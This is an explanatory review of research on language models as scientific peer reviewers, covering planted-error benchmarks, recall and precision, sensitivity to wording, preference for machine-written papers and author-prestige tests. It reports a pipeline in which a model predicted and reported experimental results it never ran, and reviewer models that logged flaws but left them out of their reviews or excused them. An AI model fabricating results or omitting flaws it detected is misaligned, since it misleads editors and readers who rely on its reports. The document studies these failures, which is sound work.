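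The researchers also tested whether the other changes were small enough to ignore, but their test allowed a difference of up to a full point in either direction on the overall score. The 0.45-point gain from automatic rewriting would also count as no change under that test. The averages are better evidence, and a fall of 0.07 points is negligible.

GPT-4o then acted as a meta-reviewer, the person who reads a paper with its reviews and the authors' reply and recommends a decision. Here, damaging the paper raised the score. The rise depended on the instructions but hardly at all on the damage:

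| Instructions to the meta-reviewer | Exaggerated claims | Missing method details | Typos and disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each quality separately | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Give only an overall score | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.32 |
| Follow ICLR's template, with brief reasons | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.47 |

Typos and missing methods are unlikely to help a paper equally, so the cause is more likely something that all the edited papers share. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may prefer text it has written itself. The experiment had no harmless rewrites for comparison, but subtracting the last column from the middle one gives at most 0.04 points, so the missing details themselves seem to have made almost no difference.

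The meta-reviewer model lowered its score in response to another reviewer's verdict, but not in response to damage to the paper itself. Changing one reviewer's conclusion to "strong reject" lowered the score by 1.65 points when the model gave only an overall score, and by 0.58 points under ICLR's template.

The preprint reports broadly similar results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All these models are now old, as are those Dycke and Gurevych tested.

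### Missed, left out or forgiven

An unchanged score can mean that the reviewer missed the flaw, or that it noticed the flaw and gave it little weight. The average change combines the two:

> average change = share noticed × change when noticed + share missed × change when missed

The average drop in score doesn't show whether a reviewer misses flaws or penalizes them lightly. If missed flaws don't affect the score, a reviewer that detects one flaw in five and deducts a full point for it lowers the average by 0.2, and so does a reviewer that detects every flaw and deducts 0.2 each time. The first needs to check papers better, while the second needs to score differently.

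Reviews from the systems that Dycke and Gurevych tested didn't contain more comments about research logic when the reasoning was flawed. This suggests that the systems missed the flaws, rather than detecting them but not judging the paper more harshly. The number of comments is weak evidence, though, because a comment about the invented 7% could replace one about weak baselines and leave the total unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a failure to find the relevant passages from a failure to recognise that the reasoning is wrong.

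Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, instead checked whether reviews identified the specific flaw. They ran newer systems on 115 of the same papers and had another model decide whether any weakness listed in the review matched the planted error. Three systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, identified 15%, 19% and 21% of the errors. ProReviewer, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, identified 27%. They did not compare scores for the damaged and original papers, so their study only partly repeats the earlier experiment.

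ProReviewer also logs its observations as it reads, before it writes the review. The researchers examined 50 cases of each kind in which the review did not name the flaw. In 44% of the cases with damaged conclusions, the log included the inconsistency. In one, ProReviewer had logged a claim as weak because it overstated the results, but the review mentioned only missing baselines and too few ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time).

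ProReviewer reported 27% of the damaged conclusions. It detected but did not report roughly 44% of the remaining 73%, which is another 32% of the total. By this estimate, it detected about 59% of the damaged conclusions and reported fewer than half of those. With damaged results, by contrast, the system never compared the altered number with the relevant table or figure in about half of the sampled cases.

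A review can reasonably leave out some flaws, because it can't list everything and a missing baseline may matter more than one inflated sentence. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for model reviewers, therefore scores whether a review finds flaws separately from how it orders them. The order score gives a critical flaw twice the weight of a minor one, and each flaw counts for less the further down the review it appears. A review with one flaw of each kind gets full marks for order if the critical one comes first and about 0.86 if it comes second. The order score measures how prominent a flaw is in the review's text, which may not match the flaw's effect on the rating the reviewer gives the paper.

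The rate at which reviews name a planted flaw also needs a baseline. In Guo's study of recent models, 50% to 79% of reviews by GPT models included the complaint that claims went beyond the evidence, compared with 17% to 33% of reviews by Gemini models. A reviewer that makes this complaint about most papers will also make it about most damaged papers, even if it has not detected the damage. The complaint counts as detection only if it identifies the planted claim, or at least appears more often in reviews of the damaged paper than in reviews of the original.

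*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found even lower rates with two older open-weight models. In ordinary reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, the models named 12.1% of 145 planted errors. They never caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Asking them to check for such contradictions raised the overall rate to 22.2%, so they had missed some errors they were able to find. Models can do much better in error-finding benchmarks, such as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of 100 errors.

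Alharbi's scores suggest that models may also forgive flaws they notice. Given only the text, the two models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A reviewer that scores bad and good papers almost the same is unlikely to lower its score much for a single flaw, even one it identifies. Alharbi does not report how the planted errors changed the scores.

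Li, Li and colleagues describe a few cases in which a model acting as meta-reviewer excused a defect it had noticed. In one, it noticed the typos but accepted the authors' assurance that they had dealt with them. In another, it saw that the authors' reply was incomplete but did not lower its score. These examples were selected and come from a different task, so they show that this can happen, but not how often a reviewer does it.

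A more direct test would be to tell the reviewer about the flaw and ask it to score the paper again. If the score then fell sharply, the reviewer must have missed the flaw the first time. If the score didn't change, the reviewer was giving the flaw little weight. Guo similarly divides the change in verdicts between releases of the same model into a part that comes from the critiques and a part that comes from how the model scores them. Nobody seems to have done this with damaged papers.

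### Is it style over substance?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested six models for sensitivity to confident wording, and Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 systems for sensitivity to broken logic. No model was in both groups, so the results don't compare the two sensitivities in the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly marks papers down for hedging, but these experiments don't show how it scores a paper whose conclusion is false.

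In the studies that varied both writing and substance with the same model, neither had much effect on scores. GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.04 points for typos and 0.07 for missing methods. For most of Dycke and Gurevych's systems, average scores stayed almost unchanged after both harmless and damaging edits. These scores seem to depend little on a paper's details, rather than to favor style. This fits the earlier finding that cutting a paper off after its introduction hardly lowered the ratings from GPT-4o systems. But typos and spelling are matters of polish, and the rewriting experiments found that framing matters much more, so a proper comparison would measure the effects of broken logic against those of confident wording.

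Some evidence suggests that newer models may do better. Guo found that Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, though Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 reported none. Among four recent models, complaints about evaluation methods were 13 to 20 percentage points more common in reviews with low ratings than in those with high ratings, so the ratings are associated with the criticisms. But the papers with those complaints may have been worse in other ways. Only an experiment that breaks a paper's reasoning and compares the scores can show how much the flaw itself lowers the rating.

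## Can the models find planted errors when asked to look for them?

In most of the experiments on broken reasoning, the models wrote general reviews, which a model can fill with sensible comments without checking any numbers. Searching a paper for errors is a separate task, and a model that does it well may still fail to flag the same errors when it writes a review.

In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), GPT-4 found the planted errors in 7 of 13 short papers. It did better when the researchers asked it directly to find errors than when they asked it to review the paper.

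Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They had language models plant 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were in the mathematics or the numbers, some misreported a cited paper, and others were more general, such as an abstract that contradicted the body of the paper. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other gave 978 lines of instructions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. The table shows the share of planted errors each model caught.

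| Model | Astrophysics, referee report | Astrophysics, checking instructions | Machine learning, referee report | Machine learning, checking instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Claude and Gemini caught far more errors with the checking instructions, so their referee reports had missed errors the models could find. GPT-5.5 gained much less in astrophysics, perhaps because it already checked those papers closely. A concise version of the instructions worked about as well for GPT-5.5, and a single added sentence nearly doubled the detection rate of the two older models that Alharbi tested.

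Even with tools, a model caught fewer errors when the request was vague. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that could write and run programs. When they asked it for a referee report on an astrophysics paper, it read the paper and replied without running any code, catching 28.8% of the errors. With the checking instructions, it wrote 21 scripts across the astrophysics runs and caught 61.0%.

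### One hundred errors in ten papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 kinds of error in statistics, measurement, causal inference and other areas. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler. A language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked its judgments. The table shows some of the results.

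| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 |

The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors, so the gain came from combining systems that miss different ones. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got a similar result with papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and pooling six models raised this to 83.3%.

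### Why missing information is hard to notice

Litvak planted some errors by changing a statement and others by deleting one. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For one of these, Litvak removed a paper's disclosures about preregistration (publishing a study plan before collecting the data) and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

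A false statement gives a reviewer something to check. If an abstract reports 120 participants and a table lists 102, a model that reads both can detect the conflict. Deleting the disclosures creates no conflict, because everything left in the paper is still true. To detect the omission, a reviewer has to know what a psychology paper should disclose and look for each item.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured this difference by giving a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lists of answers to correct. The model caught 71% of the wrong answers the researchers had added but restored only 10% of the right answers they had removed. A larger model narrowed the gap, but only by proposing many additions that didn't belong.

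The difficulty remains even when a model can compare the shortened text with the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested three models on poems with inserted or deleted lines. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the models scored about 99.5 at finding inserted lines but between 30 and 74 at finding deleted ones. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. The researchers suspect that attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier text, cannot focus on text that is missing. This may partly explain why models miss omissions in papers too, though a reviewer has the harder task of noticing them without the original. The pattern may not hold everywhere. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on clinical notes, cites a mental-health study that found the opposite with a different task and measure.

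Omissions matter for framing because leaving out an unwelcome result makes a paper more persuasive without adding a false sentence. If the data-filter paper described earlier left out the dataset on which accuracy fell, it would report two real improvements, and an error search would find nothing to contradict them. Only the code or logs might reveal the third dataset.

### How many of the other comments were wrong?

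Litvak did not measure false positives, which are comments that report an error where there is none. Without them, a high catch rate can be misleading. Suppose a paper contains ten errors, and a model makes 50 comments on it. Seven comments each identify a different error, and the other 43 are wrong. Two measures describe this result:

> recall = errors found / all errors = 7/10 = 70%
>
> precision = correct comments / all comments = 7/50 = 14%

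The model has found most of the errors, but an editor would have to sort them from 43 false alarms. A more selective model might make eight comments on the same paper, six of them correct. Its recall would be slightly lower, at 60%, but its precision would be 75%.

False alarms also make it harder to tell a flawed paper from a sound one. If someone corrected all ten errors, the first model would presumably still make all its wrong comments, so its total would fall only from 50 to 43. The selective model's total would fall from eight to two. The corrections could reasonably change a score based on the selective model's comments a good deal, but they would give little reason to change one based on the first model's.

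GPT-5.5's result in Litvak's test resembles the 50-comment case, with about 51 comments and seven planted errors caught per paper. Its precision could be anything from about 14% to 100%, because the original papers had flaws of their own and nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so some of the differences in the ranking may reflect how many comments each system made. Pooling makes this worse, because the 11 systems in the full ranking made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates.

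A language model can report errors with high precision. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had GPT-5 search published machine-learning papers for objective mistakes, then check its own list and remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining reports and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. This figure may be slightly too high, because it comes only from papers in which the system had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. In a separate test on the researchers' own papers, the system found 60% of 90 planted errors.

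Zubeldia and colleagues instead counted false alarms on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. That figure leaves out ambiguous reports, and the checks behind it relied heavily on language models. Reports of mathematical errors were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Searching harder did not necessarily produce more false alarms. On the machine-learning papers, the checking instructions raised GPT-5.5's recall by 17 percentage points, while its clearly false reports fell from 12 to 9.

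Nguyen and colleagues put one system online, and users voted down 283 of its comments. A language model classified the reasons, and the most common was that the comment was a false positive (109 comments). Few users voted, so we can't infer from these votes how common false positives were among the system's 27,587 comments.

### Errors that undermine a paper's main claims

Many planted errors are minor, and a reviewer could reasonably ignore them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to plant only errors that would invalidate one of a paper's main claims, using papers accepted at ICML 2025. Either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The error had to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.

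The researchers then removed the easy errors. They asked the model that had planted each error to find it, telling it that one of the paper's claims was now broken. If it succeeded, they discarded the error. This and the other filters left 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's. The final benchmark has 713 papers with one planted error each. People who checked 118 of the errors judged 110 valid.

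Five models received the altered PDFs and instructions to search for errors. Each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. The scoring tested whether a model had located the error, and did not require it to explain what was wrong. One test compared the returned passage with the passages affected by the error, word by word:

> similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other / words in the longer passage)

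If a model returned a 20-word sentence that differed from the altered one by four words, the similarity would be 0.8. A passage counted as a hit if its similarity was above 0.5 or if a language model judged that it corresponded to the error. This scoring differed from the agreed verdict of two human annotators in 7 of 253 cases. The table shows how often a hit appeared among a model's highest-ranked passages.

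| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 ranked the planted error first in only one of eleven papers, so an editor who read only the first item on each list would miss the other ten errors. GPT-5 and DeepSeek did better than Gemini when up to ten passages were counted, partly because they usually returned nine passages and Gemini usually returned four.

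The filtering makes these rates lower than they would be for errors in general. It also means that GPT-5 had already missed every error it planted, yet it found 31% of them in the final test. The final scoring was more lenient, which explains some of this, but a model can also miss an error on one attempt and find it on another.

### Real errors and newer scores

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that researchers make. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) therefore built a benchmark called SPOT from 91 errors in 83 published papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, which had led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, so only about one in 16 of its reports matched a known error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was next, with 10.1% recall.

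The precision figures are probably too low. Son and colleagues counted a report as false if it didn't match a known error, because their case studies suggested that the models rarely found other real errors. But the GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published machine-learning paper, most of which were probably real. If SPOT's papers are similar, some of the reports counted as false were correct.

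Newer models score much higher on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. The model found 55.2% of them with a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

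The 21% and 55% figures are not directly comparable. The 21% covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found in the category breakdown. In that breakdown, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in at least one of four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted descriptions of an error that the original scoring might have rejected. Their results show that a tool can now find most of the serious mathematical errors in a small set of real papers, but they measured only recall. When they offered the tool to conference authors, more than 90% of those who answered a survey found it helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

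Nobody seems to have published newer scores on FLAWS, but *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of progress. It tested several generations of models on the same 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a planted flaw in its method. A model got credit only if it chose the sounder design in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

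Newer models don't always catch more errors. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught seven fewer than the older Opus 4.6, though it also made fewer comments. Two small open models built for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, so a conference can't assume that a recent review system will find errors well.

### Does better error-finding make scores less sensitive to wording?

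A reviewer that can work out which claims the evidence supports may rely less on how confident a paper sounds. But finding errors and scoring papers are different tasks, and a model that checks every number correctly could still treat "may" as a sign of weak research.

The mistakes that Ebadian and colleagues describe suggest that this gap is real. The models often noticed the planted flaw but excused it because the method was standard practice or the design gave a plausible reason for it. One model saw that a design let information leak into training but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose better when told that one design contained a flaw. All the models did worse when they scored each design separately, as paper reviewers usually do. The designs differed in substance as well as wording, so the results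 don't measure sensitivity to wording alone, but they show that a model can find a flaw without giving it much weight.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether models that find more errors are less sensitive to wording. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, appear in both Litvak's test and the rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. GPT-5.5 caught more errors and was less sensitive to confident wording, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Sonnet found most of the planted errors and still strongly favored confidently worded papers, so a model can be good at finding errors and also be sensitive to wording.

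## Do language-model reviewers prefer papers written by language models?

In most of the experiments so far, people had done the research and written the original papers, and language models changed only the text. *LLM-REVal* compared human papers with papers that a language model had both researched and written. The model reviewer gave the generated papers higher scores on average and accepted many more of them.

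### One hundred pairs of papers

The researchers collected 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics such as code generation and hallucination. They gave each submission's keywords to an automated system that searched the literature, picked an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in ICLR's format. DeepSeek-R1 generated the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the papers. Each submission and its generated counterpart therefore share a topic but report different research.

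DeepSeek-R1 was also the reviewer. It scored each paper as three different reviewers, replied to them as the authors, scored the paper again as each reviewer, and gave a seventh score as the area chair. Papers with an average score of 6 or more counted as accepted. In a trial on 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system's decisions matched the real ones 73.7% of the time. That trial left out papers with human scores between 4 and 6, which are the hardest to decide.

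| | Human papers | Generated papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score within the pair | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The other 8% of pairs tied. The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points because the acceptance threshold lies between the two averages and most papers scored close to it.

### What human judges preferred

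The researchers then asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the generated paper had outscored the human one by the most, averaging 6.5 against 5.68. Two people judged each pair without knowing which paper was generated. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the generated one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

Those percentages come from only 30 judgments, 17 for the human paper and 10 for the generated one. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that people prefer human papers. It is better evidence that they don't share the model's preference, because if they had favored the generated paper 70% of the time, it would very rarely have received as few as 10 of the 27 votes.

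People's disagreement with the model's scores on the pairs with the largest gaps is informative. If the scores tracked quality, people should have agreed with them most readily on these pairs. But choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also picks out the model's biggest mistakes, so we can't infer what people would have preferred across all 100 pairs.

Only seven of the 13 judges had reviewed papers before, and three had co-written the study and may have recognized the generated papers. The researchers had also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers so that these wouldn't reveal which papers were human. This should have hurt the human papers, but they still got more votes.

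### The generated papers had invented results

The most serious problem with the comparison is that nobody ran the experiments in the generated papers. The researchers had the model predict the results, because real experiments would have taken too long and the model was not good enough at coding.

Real experiments often give mixed results, like the data filter that lowered accuracy on one of its three datasets. A language model that reports predicted results instead of running the experiment can easily have its method win on every dataset. A reviewer that sees only the paper might then score it higher because its evidence looks stronger. That would be a failure to detect fabrication rather than a preference for machine-written prose.

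The human judges saw the same invented results and mostly weren't persuaded, which is some evidence against this explanation. But people may have been more suspicious of results that looked too good. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the generated papers' experiments, or have people and models write up the same results.

Another concern is that DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, so the reviewer may have favored its own model family. To check this, the researchers had other models review the papers on three of the ten topics. The generated papers scored higher by 0.18 points with GPT-4o and 0.35 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.26 with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also used Qwen3 but don't report its scores for this comparison. The preference therefore appears even when the reviewer and the writer come from different families. The check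 doesn't address the concern about the invented results, since every reviewer read the same papers.

### Does the reviewer like the style?

The researchers' first explanation for the gap is that model reviewers reward features typical of machine-written prose. They measured the language of all 200 papers, excluding appendices, and correlated each measure with the score.

| Measure | Human papers | Generated papers | Correlation with score |
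|---|---|---|---|
| Length of paper | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Length of sentences | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade level | 11.5 | 13.3 | 0.19 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 4.2 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of subordinate clauses | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

The generated papers have shorter sentences but a higher grade level, so their words must be longer. They also repeat themselves less.

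The correlations add very little because they pool the two kinds of paper. Generated papers score higher and differ on every measure, so each measure would tend to correlate with the score even if the reviewer ignored style and responded only to the invented results. Every correlation has the sign that this would produce. Correlations among the human-written papers alone would be more useful.

The polishing test described earlier is better evidence because it started from human papers with real results. Scores rose by 0.25 points after polishing, nearly as much as the gap between human and generated papers. Polishing also moved most of the language measures toward those of the generated papers. So machine rewriting probably raises this reviewer's scores, whichever feature of the prose is responsible.

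### Rounds of revision

DeepSeek-V3 revised the papers that scored below 6 (22 generated and 35 human-written) in response to their reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them again. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the generated papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human-written ones. The system had accepted every generated paper after two revisions, while 5% of the human-written papers still scored below 6 after five.

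Regression to the mean probably accounts for part of these gains. The other reviewers' scores provide a check because they were not used to select the papers. Scores for the revised generated papers rose by 0.30 points with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.19 with Qwen3, 0.10 with GPT-4o and no increase with Gemini. Much of DeepSeek-R1's increase may therefore be due to regression, or to the revisions having addressed its own criticisms.

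Some of the improvement was real. Two of the study's co-authors judged that the revisions had made improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix, or 47%. (The paper's counts seem to leave 194 such problems, which would make it 42%.) But when Hatzel and colleagues put papers through up to ten rounds of model-guided revision, overall scores rose significantly for at most 35% of them.

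*LLM-REVal* treats the human papers that never reached 6 as valuable work that the model undervalued. This reading is generous, because ICLR's human reviewers gave those papers about 5 out of 10 and the conference is known to have accepted only one. The other three models also gave them averages between 5.3 and 5.8, so the human and model scores largely matched in rating these papers as borderline or a little worse.

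### A dislike of critical statements?

The researchers arrived at the second explanation after noticing that low-scoring human papers often dealt with bias, risks, adversarial attacks or limitations. They counted words such as "failure", "bias" and "vulnerable" in the abstracts. Human papers with more of these words got lower scores, but generated papers with more of them got higher scores. The researchers conclude that model reviewers dislike critical statements, and that generated papers avoid the penalty by framing the same topics positively.

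The pattern could also come from differences in the kind of research. A human-written paper with "failure" in its abstract may be reporting a failure as its main finding, while a generated paper may use the word for a problem that it then solves. A reviewer that preferred new methods to critical findings would produce both trends, regardless of tone.

The one complete review that *LLM-REVal* prints fits this alternative. It concerns a paper on social bias in language models' predictions from tables of data. All three simulated reviewers called the topic important, but they objected that the paper offered little novelty and no new way to reduce the bias, not that it was negative.

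The sentiment analysis also gives little support to the researchers' claim. They report that sentiment in the human abstracts correlated positively with the number of negative words, which, read literally, means that abstracts with more negative words were more positive in tone. A direct test would take papers with critical findings and write a gloomy and an upbeat version of each. *LLM-REVal* did not do this, so a dislike of critical statements remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

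### The same research with two abstracts

A fairer comparison keeps the research fixed and changes only who writes about it. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) did this with the abstracts of 100 papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each read a paper without its abstract and wrote a new one of about the same length. Eight models then saw each pair of human and machine abstracts, in both orders, as if they came from two different papers, and chose which paper to include in a literature review.

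On average, the eight models chose GPT-4's abstract over the human-written one 73% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 58% of the time. Research assistants who compared the abstracts blind chose GPT-4's 65% of the time and GPT-3.5's 53%, leaving out cases where they had no preference. The models therefore chose the machine-written abstracts only about 8 and 5 percentage points more often than people did, and Laurito and colleagues call the result for papers inconclusive. GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. Their test with product descriptions gave a much clearer result, because the models preferred the machine-written text while people preferred the human-written text.

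Style can also affect a choice between two abstracts more easily than it can affect the score of a full paper. No published study seems to have had model reviewers score two full papers written from the same experiments, one by a person and one by a model.

### Self-preference or a shared taste?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text from itself or its model family above comparable text from others. In an influential early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that three models rated their own summaries higher, and linked this preference to the models' ability to recognize their own writing.

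A model may not need to recognize its own writing to prefer it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own prose is predictable to it, so it would score well. Other models' prose may be predictable too, which would produce a general preference for machine-written text.

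Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own text may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that when strong judges favored their own answers on tasks with checkable answers, the preference was usually justified because their answers were right. When Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of texts of equal quality, eight favored their own text and nine favored the other.

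Żatuchin looked for self-preference in a later version of the abstract experiment, in which the same five models wrote the abstracts and chose between them and the human ones. The analysis splits the share of times that a model picks a machine-written abstract into four parts, plus noise:

> share = overall average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the chooser + own-model bonus

The writer's appeal accounts for a model whose abstracts every chooser tends to pick, and the chooser's leaning accounts for a model that tends to pick machine-written text from any source. The bonus applies only when a model judges its own abstract. For paper abstracts it was −0.010, meaning models chose their own text about one percentage point less often than the other parts predicted (p = 0.74). The test had an 88% chance of detecting a bonus of five percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

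Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Other researchers have found that models favor output from their own family by 3 to 12 percentage points in some tasks, which could help explain why GPT reviewers gained more than Claude from GPT's rewriting in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. Family seems to matter less when the judge has a definite fact to check. When Zubeldia and colleagues had models decide whether reviews had caught a planted error, the models did not meaningfully favor reviews from their own family.

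Models that prefer machine-written prose may still favor text they believe a person wrote. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, asked 556 people and 13 models to compare literary passages with GPT-4's versions of them, sometimes with the labels swapped. Both groups favored whichever version was labeled as human-written, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong, according to the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025). If the same bias applies to papers, one that names an AI system as its author could lose points for the label while gaining them for the prose.

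### Machine-written papers at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for a preference in real reviews. They estimated from vocabulary how much of each paper and review a language model had written, and counted anything above 15% as machine-assisted. The average ratings from ICLR 2024 and 2025 at first suggest favoritism:

| | Human review | Machine-assisted review | Difference |
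|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Machine-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Machine-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for machine-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. In this comparison, the 0.38-point difference shrank to 0.096 points and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.058).

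The researchers attribute most of the original difference to leniency toward weak papers. Machine-assisted reviews rated the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but rated good papers about the same. Machine-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from the leniency than other papers did. A small preference could still exist, because once the papers were sorted by quality, each group contained between 29 and 173 machine-assisted papers, too few to detect an effect of a tenth of a point.

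A person was responsible for most of these reviews and may have changed the model's rating, so the researchers also had GPT-4o write reviews on its own. At ICLR 2025, its ratings exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for machine-assisted papers and 1.62 for the rest. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, so its ratings were bound to exceed the human ones most for the papers that people rated lowest. This could explain the difference without any preference for machine-assisted papers. Across ICLR, people rated those papers about a point lower than others. If the same was true of this sample, GPT-4o rated them lower too, by about a third of a point. Among accepted papers, the gap between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ones was no larger for machine-assisted papers than for the rest.

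The papers above were mostly human work with some machine-written text. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform that takes submissions from both people and AI systems. Its AI reviewers gave generated papers lower average scores than human ones, both among the papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected. The generated papers may well have been worse. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers gave 140 papers from an automated research system an average rating of 3.23, and only 11.4% reached the acceptance threshold. The *AiraXiv* result therefore makes it unlikely that AI reviewers favor machine-written prose enough to outweigh a real difference in quality, but a smaller preference could easily have gone undetected.

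## Do author names and affiliations change scores?

An experimenter can change the names and affiliations on a paper without changing the rest of the text, so their effect is easier to test than that of tone or polish. The method comes from studies of hiring, in which economists sent employers CVs under different names and compared the responses. The names were assigned at random, so a consistent difference in the responses must come from the names.

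The method suits language models even better, because a model keeps no memory between separate requests, so it can review one manuscript thousands of times under different names. Hiring studies need many different CVs, because an employer would notice receiving the same one twice.

### A small penalty for less prestigious universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, took ten recent articles from the journal PNAS: four from the physical sciences and mathematics, three from biology and medicine, and three from the social sciences. They attributed each article to 40 invented authors, whose names signalled gender and race, at four real universities. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. Each pair had one prestigious and one less prestigious university in the same state, so geography could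 not explain much of a difference. GPT-4o-mini judged every combination 50 times, both as a journal editor and as a specialist reviewer. It also judged each article 50 times without an author.

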